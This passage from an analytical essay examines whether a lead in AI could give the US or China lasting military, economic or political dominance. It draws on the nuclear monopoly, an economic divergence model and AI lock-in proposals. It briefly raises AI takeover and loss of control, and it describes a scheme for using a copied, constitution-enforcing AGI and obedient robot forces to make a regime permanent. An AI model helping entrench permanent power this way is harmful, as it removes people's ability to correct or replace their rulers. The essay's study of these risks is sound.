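The leader would also have to stay ahead, and Aschenbrenner himself gives good reasons to doubt that it could. He expected Western companies' better algorithms to be worth as much, within a few years, as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought China could steal them because security at the American companies was so poor. Someone could pass on the essential recipe "in a one-hour call". China might even steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If it were less cautious than the United States, it might then reach superintelligence first.

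A follower can sometimes gain some of a leader's AI abilities without breaking into its systems. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress came from distillation.

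Copying only brings a follower to where the leader was, so a stolen model may soon be out of date if the leader's AI is already designing its successor. The thief also needs chips to run it on. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's next AI chip is about a twenty-fifth as fast as Nvidia's newest on low-precision calculations. With the same number of chips, China could run far fewer copies of a stolen AI researcher than its American owners could. Tighter American rules on renting chips abroad have also reportedly forced Zhipu to delay new models.

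These barriers could well preserve a lead for some time. To make it permanent, the leader would have to keep its secrets and its advantage in chips until it no longer needed them. One theft at a critical moment could give the rival its own automated researcher.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

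More recent measurements mostly fall within that range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), tested only hacking skills. It found that DeepSeek's model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. The gap was a little longer on tests that simulate a whole cyberattack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3, again only for hacking.

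Chinese models could still be several months behind American ones, even though their test scores are now close. Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Later in the year, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, published in Mint, reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's estimate of 3%, made after a new DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on a set of tests where Anthropic's model scored 83.4. When good models get most of the questions right, their scores bunch together even if one is much better at harder work. A percentage gap also doesn't measure how long the follower will need to catch up.

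Rankings change quickly too. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, but by mid-September it was ninth. In November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that hurt Chinese models slightly. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies manage to prevent distillation. The gap between public models is probably best put at four to nine months, but nobody outside the companies and governments concerned can say much about secret ones.

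### What a few months are worth

The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag is about eight points. According to Epoch AI, that is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An engineer or a hacker would prefer the newer model, but a country that had GPT-5.5 would be very unlikely to be able to disarm a country that had GPT-5.

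Aschenbrenner's argument depends on much faster progress. The table converts a lead in calendar time into years of military progress at the ordinary rate. For simplicity, it assumes that new technology reaches the armed forces without delay.

| Speed of military progress | A seven-month lead is worth | A two-year lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 months | 2 years |
| 10 times faster | about 6 years | 20 years |
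| 40 times faster | about 23 years | 80 years |

At Aschenbrenner's rate of a century of progress in a decade, today's seven-month gap would equal about six years of progress at the normal rate. That lead could win battles, but it falls well short of the 20 to 30 years in his Gulf War comparison. For seven months to equal 20 to 30 years, progress would have to be roughly 34 to 51 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner does allow for progress this abrupt when he says that months could separate human-level AI from superhuman AI.

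In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander imagines an extreme case in which Americans go to bed with China six months ahead in AI and wake up to find that it has fusion, nanotechnology and starships. In less extreme cases, AI is more like stealth aircraft, to which he compares it, and the country that is behind just has somewhat worse AI. Nuclear weapons were different because a country without them had no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city.

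Military progress may also be much slower than progress in research, since Bauschard's point about factories and logistics applies here. Fearon adds that turning a design into a working force takes thousands of small decisions, many of which people will argue about. He suspects the biggest military advantage will go to whichever country best reorganises its defence industry, which is largely a political task. Aschenbrenner hopes that robots will remove much of the delay, and his hacking scenario doesn't require factories. But Fearon expects hacking alone to have only temporary effects.

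Faster progress also doesn't give the leader more time. A follower on the same path seven months behind will reach every milestone seven months later, however impressive the milestones are. Faster progress makes the leader stronger during those months, but the leader still has to use them to make its advantage last.

### "Then what?"

The writer Gwern Branwen asks what that something would be in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. Xi Jinping realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and starts a crash programme, which will be easier because everyone now knows AGI is possible and is learning more about how to build it. What does Washington do in the meantime?

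Gwern lists several things the United States could do with a lead. It could hack the Chinese projects as heavily as it dared without starting a nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or buy China off by sharing the technology. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese systems arrived. He suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest at the time. He rejects "ask the AGI" as a plan because the suggestions that would work may be ones the government is unwilling to carry out.

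Aschenbrenner gave a partial answer before Gwern's challenge became well known. His answer is the bargain described earlier, in which China would accept limits on AI because refusing looked worse. But if China were only a year behind and its nuclear weapons still worked, refusing wouldn't look worse, because China could keep building. The offer becomes hard to refuse only if the United States can credibly threaten to stop the Chinese programme by force.

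People who fear a Chinese victory face the same question. If China took the lead, it too would have limited time to stop the United States from catching up, and would face a large nuclear arsenal while it tried. An authoritarian government might be more willing to use sabotage or force, but it would still need to know that they would work.

Politicians rarely say how large a lead they want, perhaps because they haven't decided what it is for. In Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. No one had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a bigger lead would always be better.

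### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was in a similar position when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that many of the bomb's developers had expected a lasting strategic advantage.

The American nuclear lead helped to end the war with Japan and probably made Soviet leaders more careful, but the United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union or stop its nuclear programme. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control and eventually required it to give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and forgo a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and it refused. When Stalin blockaded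 West Berlin in 1948, the United States moved bombers to Britain but did not use them, and supplied the city by air.

The United States held back partly because it had few bombs at first, perhaps a dozen in mid-1947, and few aircraft that could deliver them. It could not be sure that they would defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, whose army might have responded by overrunning western Europe. Americans had also just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home. A preventive attack would have killed huge numbers of civilians in a country that had recently been an ally. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union anyway. Gwern thinks this might in theory have preserved the monopoly but "was never going to happen".

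American officials also thought they had more time. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the next month. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had helped them, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design.

AI would remove some of these obstacles. A country can copy software far faster than the United States could produce plutonium in 1947, so the leader might not face the same shortage. The leader might also disable a rival's data centres without killing anyone, which would be easier for a president to approve than a nuclear attack on Moscow. It could also use AI to monitor the rival's progress, perhaps avoiding the CIA's mistake.

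In other ways the task would be harder. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons during the American monopoly, but a country that loses an AI race today could strike the winner's cities. The winner would probably also have less time, if its lead is months rather than the four years the monopoly lasted. The nuclear monopoly was about as sharp an advantage as one country has ever had over another. If the United States could not turn that into lasting dominance, a country with somewhat better AI is unlikely to manage it. A country with vastly better AI might, but the precedent is still a reason not to assume that a country with a decisive weapon will use it.

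The US nuclear monopoly is only one case. Harry Truman led a tired democracy, and another leader might have chosen differently. Someone who expected an AI monopoly to last only a few months might also feel much more pressure to act than American officials who thought they had years.

### What the winner would have to do

To make the defeat last, the winner would have to use its lead to stop the loser from ever building a comparable system. It could try to destroy the loser's data centres and chip factories, but this would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and the loser could rebuild. Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, but the winner would have to keep finding and sabotaging every new site. An agreement with inspections would be more stable, but it would last only while the loser feared the consequences of leaving.

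To turn a lead in AI into lasting military dominance, the winner would first have to capture or destroy the loser's nuclear weapons, build defences good enough to make them useless, or find terms that the loser would accept without using them. It would then have to guard against theft, defections and third countries that might sell the loser what it lacked. The winner's later governments would also have to want to keep the loser down.

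Aschenbrenner points to nuclear non-proliferation as proof that a leading country can enforce such rules. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb, and backed the system with its military power. This helped restrain many countries that had not yet built a bomb, but it never disarmed America's main rivals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when the Soviet Union and China already had nuclear weapons, and it recognised them as nuclear powers.

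## When does an economic lead in AI become impossible to close?

A country might also pull ahead without attacking anyone, just by growing faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would reinforce itself. Sytsma calls the second case a "decisive economic advantage", and even a small lead can start one.

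The preface says that falling behind in this way becomes "essentially permanent", but in the conclusion Sytsma writes that the outcome does not have to be permanent, since conditions can change and a follower can in principle contest the lead. He adds that a richer country could not necessarily force a poorer one to do anything.

### What the model tracks

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single good using capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a human can. The gaps between them are differences of natural logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

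The technology gap, $\Delta x$, is the difference in how productive each side's methods are. The deployment gap, $\Delta z$, is the difference in how far each side has put AI to work. The hardware gap, $\Delta h$, covers the chips, data centres and power that run the AI, and the capital gap, $\Delta\kappa$, covers other productive assets, such as ordinary factories. Together they determine the gap in income per person:

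$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The technology gap changes each year by

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

The first term, $\phi$, is a temporary head start in research. The second is the gap's effect on its own growth. If $\lambda_x$ is negative, the follower catches up by copying and learning, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap every five years. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The last term is learning by doing. A country that runs more AI gains more data and experience, and $\beta$ measures how much this improves its technology. The equation takes the smaller of $\Delta z$ and $\Delta h$ because a country learns only from the AI it has the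 hardware to run.

For deployment, the equation is

$$\frac{d\,\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(0,\ \Delta z - \Delta h)$$

The leader may start with an advantage in adopting AI ($\xi$), perhaps because of lighter regulation. Better technology also makes AI cheaper and more reliable, so companies use more of it ($\rho$). The gap narrows as the leader's market fills up and the follower imitates it ($\lambda_z$). The final term is a brake, with strength $\tau$, that applies when deployment runs ahead of hardware.

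Hardware follows a simpler rule:

$$\frac{d\,\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

After any head start ($\psi$), the leader turns some of its extra income into chips and data centres ($\mu$), while the follower builds its own, which narrows the lead ($\lambda_h$).

Capital can adjust at two speeds. In the fast version, investors immediately fund whatever better technology has made profitable. If capital costs the same on both sides and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is then just $\Delta x + \Delta z$. In the slow version, the capital gap gradually follows the income gap:

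$$\frac{d\,\Delta\kappa}{dt} = \delta_K(\Delta y - \Delta\kappa)$$

where $\delta_K$ is the rate at which capital wears out. The leader gets 70% of the benefit of better technology and wider deployment at once, and the rest over years as it builds new factories. Slow capital therefore gives the follower more time, but it can't turn a growing technology gap into a shrinking one.

### When a lead fades

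The mathematics is simplest if hardware is plentiful, capital adjusts quickly and the head starts have run out. Two equations then decide the outcome:

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z \qquad\qquad \frac{d\,\Delta z}{dt} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

If both self-feedbacks, $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$, are negative, the gaps shrink when

$$\lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

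and grow when $\beta\rho$ is larger. To see why, suppose the deployment gap settles where its two terms cancel, at $\rho\,\Delta x/|\lambda_z|$. Each year the technology gap then loses $|\lambda_x|\,\Delta x$ to catch-up and gains $\beta\rho\,\Delta x/|\lambda_z|$ from learning. Catch-up wins if $|\lambda_x||\lambda_z|$ exceeds $\beta\rho$. If $\lambda_x$ is positive while $\lambda_z$ is negative, their product is negative, so the lead always grows.

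In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "scaling wall", both self-feedbacks are −0.25 and the cross-feedbacks, $\beta$ and $\rho$, are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the self-feedbacks (0.0625) exceeds the product of the cross-feedbacks (0.005), so the lead fades, with a half-life of at most about four years. In another case, the "development flywheel", both self-feedbacks are −0.2 and both cross-feedbacks are 0.9. The products are then 0.04 and 0.81, so the lead grows, and with plentiful hardware the log gap would double roughly every year. Each doubling squares the ratio between the two countries, so a country 10% richer than its rival would be 21% richer after one year, about twice as rich after three, and 21 times as rich after five.

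Hardware shortages slow the growth of the lead. With the flywheel case's hardware figures, the log gap would double about every four and a half years once chips and data centres became the bottleneck. It would keep growing because the leader would still spend its extra income on hardware and learn from the AI it ran. With fast capital, this loop widens the lead if $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$. The flywheel case meets this condition, with 0.09 on the left and 0.02 on the right.

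A lead can also fade very slowly. In the "stable gap" case, only the hardware bottleneck stops the lead from growing, and with the values used in that case, the lead would eventually halve about every 32 years. The follower would recover, but many of the people who lived through its defeat would be dead by then.

### The results of 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, treating every value within a range as equally likely.

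| Parameter | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Technology self-feedback, $\lambda_x$ | −0.30 to 0.50 | Studies of how fast research loses its value (low end); estimates for an intelligence explosion (high end) |
| Deployment self-feedback, $\lambda_z$ | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| Hardware self-feedback, $\lambda_h$ | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
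| Cross-feedbacks, $\beta$ and $\rho$ | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| Reinvestment in hardware, $\mu$ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's cloud spending (low end); wartime mobilisation (high end) |
| Hardware brake, $\tau$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | Chosen to be wide |

The simulations also varied the size of the head start and the productivity of an AI worker, which ranged from one to 16 times that of a human. The head starts lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Each length had 500 simulations with fast capital and 500 with slow capital.

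In 21% of the simulations, the feedbacks made the lead fade. In 51%, the leader was at least 100 times richer by year 20. If the two economies started out equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to get that far ahead. If such a leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, its annual hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire economy.

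In the remaining 28%, the feedbacks favoured the leader, but after 20 years it was on average only about 30% richer. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, because the gap would keep growing if nothing changed. A government whose rival was 30% richer after two decades would probably not consider itself permanently subordinated.

| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
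|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the lead faded, which was between 20% and 24% of the time in every version.

AI sped up its own development ($\lambda_x > 0$) in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations with a 100-fold gap, or 96%. These simulations took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In another 80, which generally took longer, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware. The feedback loop between deployment and learning produced only two such gaps on its own, mainly because fast deployment soon runs into hardware shortages.

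### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma reran the simulations that had ended in a 100-fold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20.

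| Policy | Strength | AI speeds up its own development | It does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years if AI was improving itself and 6.9 years if it wasn't. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped most when AI was improving itself. In that case, early, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes.

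Sytsma concludes that acting early works better than acting more forcefully later. His results support this better for self-improving AI than for the other cases. In those other cases, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and tripling the strength of a fairly late intervention raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

The figures also depend on how effective he assumes a policy can be. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, so a starting value of 0.3 would fall only to 0.24, which is still well above zero, and the lead would keep growing. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. America and its allies could withhold chipmaking tools from a leading China, and China could withhold rare earths from a leading America, but a country five times poorer than its rival might not keep that leverage for long.

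### Why these shares are not probabilities

The results depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they do not mean that the loser of an AI race has a 51% chance of ending up 100 times poorer. Within those ranges, a positive $\lambda_x$ guarantees a growing lead, and five-eighths of the range for $\lambda_x$ is positive. His choice of ranges therefore guaranteed that the lead would grow in about 62.5% of the simulations.

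The headline figure depends heavily on whether $\lambda_x$ is positive. Roughly 78% of the simulations with a positive $\lambda_x$ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the others. If those rates are right but $\lambda_x$ has only a 10% chance of being positive, the probability of a 100-fold gap is about 13%. The simulations can't establish how likely $\lambda_x$ is to be positive.

Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.5 from a chain of guesses. He began with an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, and took a value of four. He then assumed that half of software progress would matter for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive the follower's copying. His use of the result as $\lambda_x$ is also questionable, because it makes the yearly addition to the log gap grow as the gap widens. That is a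 much stronger assumption than a fixed speed-up of this kind, which would add about the same amount every year.

The model may also underrate catch-up, since in reality a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. He also holds the parameters constant for 20 years and leaves out alliances and ordinary trade. But a lead could still reinforce itself when he let AI replace human workers only imperfectly, although the timing would probably change.

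Sytsma's model leaves out loss of control, which is its most important omission for a comparison with AI takeover. He assumes that AI systems reliably pursue their operators' goals and stay under human oversight, and he tells readers to treat the results as conditional on that. But 96% of his extreme outcomes involve AI that accelerates its own development, the situation in which many researchers most fear losing control. In some of those outcomes, there might be no victorious state for the loser to be subordinate to. The model can help us judge how bad it would be to lose to a country that controls its AI, but it can't show that such a defeat would be worse than an AI takeover.

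### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson describes a different route to a similar outcome in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, if two countries both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their economies stays the same. He thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

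His illustration uses the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with an output of 1. By the time the first has grown tenfold, to 20, the second has reached only about 1.8. The larger economy has gone from twice the size of the smaller one to 11 times, without any better technology or policies. Real growth would eventually hit physical limits, but the gap could be enormous by then.

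Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He considers it plausible that one could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and he thinks a comparable shift could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. China might also pass half if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

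No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and if America cut itself off from trade, it would have to recreate decades of ASML's work. Davidson doesn't think this dependence would be enough to protect the other countries. If a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output by two-thirds, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover. The threat of a break might also win the leader favourable terms.

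He takes copying much more seriously. A follower can buy the leader's product and take it apart instead of having to invent its own. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to imitate just by publishing a graph of how it performed. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A superintelligent system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would make it very hard to stop Germany from acquiring the robots.

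Davidson therefore expects technology to spread a good deal by default. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop that spread, which would lose its own companies some sales. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also attempt it. Someone worried about a Chinese victory would have to ask whether China could hold together as large a bloc and whether its companies would give up the foreign sales.

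### Can a follower copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees with Davidson about how easily the leader's technology would spread. In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology were advancing 100 times faster than normal, human engineers who took a year to copy a product would finish long after it was obsolete. Spies would also have fewer people to bribe or recruit, because AI systems would be doing the secret work.

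Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as it speeds up invention. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson conceded that during a fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast, and that copying could well be too slow to keep up. But he expects the software explosion to reach its limits eventually. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could catch up if the leader still needed many years to build its robots and factories. Kokotajlo thinks the software explosion and the industrial buildup would overlap, and that the leader might have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time its rivals' AI was ready.

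Copying at a constant rate can limit a leader's advantage even if the follower's own research never catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's faster research adds two points to the gap each month and copying removes 10% of it. The gap would stop growing at 20 points, where copying removes as much as research adds. If the leader then lost its research advantage, the gap would halve in less than seven months. Copying does not limit the lead in this way if the leader's research advantage keeps growing, if copying becomes very slow, as Kokotajlo expects, or if the leader uses its lead to end the race. In the baseline model, the period of rapid progress ends as soon as one country reaches the final milestone,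 but the paper acknowledges that this is an assumption.

The follower has better prospects in other models than in most of Sytsma's simulations. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies and finds "U.S. leading and China accelerating". The United States keeps a stable lead while AI mainly assists people. As AI starts to produce things independently, growth depends more on the number and capability of a country's AI agents, which gives China a chance to catch up. This is only one simulation, and its result depends on China's supply of agents continuing to grow quickly, which chip shortages could prevent.

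A country can also recover its income by importing AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country with no AI industry whose companies use foreign AI over the internet. The country's technology moves towards the world frontier, and moves faster when technology spreads more easily. But the country would still be dependent on foreign suppliers. To escape subordination, it would need its own models and chips, or at least several competing suppliers.

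History gives some support to both sides. The industrialised countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world in the 19th century, in what historians call the Great Divergence. After Britain defeated China in 1842, foreign powers imposed trade terms and legal privileges there, and Britain and the United States gave up the last of those privileges only in 1943. China's economy took decades longer to become a serious rival. The economic gap made China's subordination possible but not permanent. Kokotajlo doubts that anything like decolonisation would follow an AI-driven industrial explosion, and an AI-enabled gap could be much wider than the one between Victorian Britain and Qing China.

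*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI could cause a second such split. It notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. The highest forecast it collects for AI that only partly replaces human workers is a 45% increase in national output after ten years. Even if one country got all of that increase and its rival got none, the gap between them would be far less than 100-fold. The Council leaves AGI out of its main analysis, but it cites a model in which AI that could do every human task raises growth to 45% a year. At that rate, a country would take about 12 years to become 100 times as rich as a rival that started out equal and didn't grow.

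### From wealth to lasting control

A much richer country can't necessarily rule a poorer one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. So reaching the 100-fold threshold in the RAND simulations wouldn't necessarily let a country dominate its rival. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the leader destroy the other side's nuclear forces. To do that, the leader would still have to solve the problems Fearon describes.

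Faster growth can also keep a leader ahead for only so long. Davidson expects the leader to reach the limits of technology eventually and stop growing, after which the other countries would catch up. Even a country with 90% of world output would then lose its advantage, unless it had used its time ahead to take something its rivals could not copy, which he suggests might be the resources of space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology. But a country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of those resources, especially if the others realised what was at stake and had the means to stop it from taking more.

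## Could a victorious state with advanced AI rule forever?

A state that had disarmed or outgrown its rival would still have to stay in power. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a lasting regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this, and Nazi Germany lasted 12 years despite Hitler's claim that it would last a thousand.

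"Forever" is a demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of falling within 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%.

### What has brought regimes down

The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He starts with a passage from George Orwell's *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it allows a strong and discontented middle group to form, or it loses the will to govern.

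Caplan thinks revolt matters less than people suppose. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), he argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution disciplines dictators.

Conquest ended Nazi Germany, and Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. The Soviet Union and China changed course after their dictators died. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the country broke up. Caplan believes the Politburo could have prevented this by considering only hard-liners.

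Successors lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries next door, and senior officials saw them first-hand. A regime could shut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would escape this problem, as Bostrom also argued about his singleton. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these are guesses, but he thinks the risk depends heavily on whether other countries survive.

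Rulers also depend on their soldiers. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides after days of protests, and a firing squad shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, three days later. Empires have often faced several of these problems at once. When Britain left India in 1947, the Second World War had drained British finances, a mass movement was demanding independence, Indian sailors had recently mutinied, and the government in London no longer wanted to keep India.

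### How AI could remove these threats

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case for lasting rule. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A ruler with such AI could replace every soldier, police officer and administrator who might one day refuse an order, as Romanian soldiers did in 1989 when they joined their fellow citizens against Ceaușescu. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also expects perfectly obedient robot forces to put an end to coups and popular rebellions.

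The rulers would also need their wishes to outlast them. The philosopher William MacAskill describes one method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025):

1. The rulers write a constitution, which can be very complicated, and train an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it.
2. They put this AGI in charge of the country, or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to it.
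3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
4. As the working AI systems learn and change, the rulers reload the original AGI to check that the others still follow the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant. The stored data need not decay either, because a computer can keep several copies and correct any that disagree with the majority. Each extra copy makes an uncorrected random error much less likely.

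AI could ease the problem of succession in other ways. It might speed up medical research enough to stop ageing, or let a dictator train an AI that closely imitated him. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Ending ageing might not prolong dictatorships much on its own. Finnveden and his co-authors cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that it would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most dictators fall for other reasons first.

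An example with invented numbers shows why an ageless ruler could still matter. Suppose a dictator has a 2% chance each year of dying naturally and a 5% chance of losing power in some other way. He can expect to rule for about 14 years. Eliminating only ageing would raise this to 20 years, and eliminating only the other threats would raise it to 50. He could rule forever only if he eliminated both.

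To prevent revolt, the regime could assign an AI to watch every person. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that in 2022, $10 an hour could rent roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, which comes to about $88,000 a year per person. They note that computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so by 2032 the cost might be between $300 and $15,000 a year. They doubt that a regime would need to go this far, since it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons, setting up a rival institution of similar strength, or escaping into space to do either.

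Caplan doubted that surveillance of ordinary people would prolong a regime much, since old-fashioned secret police were already good at watching them. He worried more about technology, such as brain scans, that could find hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. Obedient machines would make those sceptics less dangerous to the regime, because an official who lost faith could no longer persuade part of the army to follow him.

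Beliefs could also stop changing. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. The population of a dictatorship might then sincerely support it. New inventions have often changed people's beliefs, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism, but this would end once people had invented everything important.

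### The conditions

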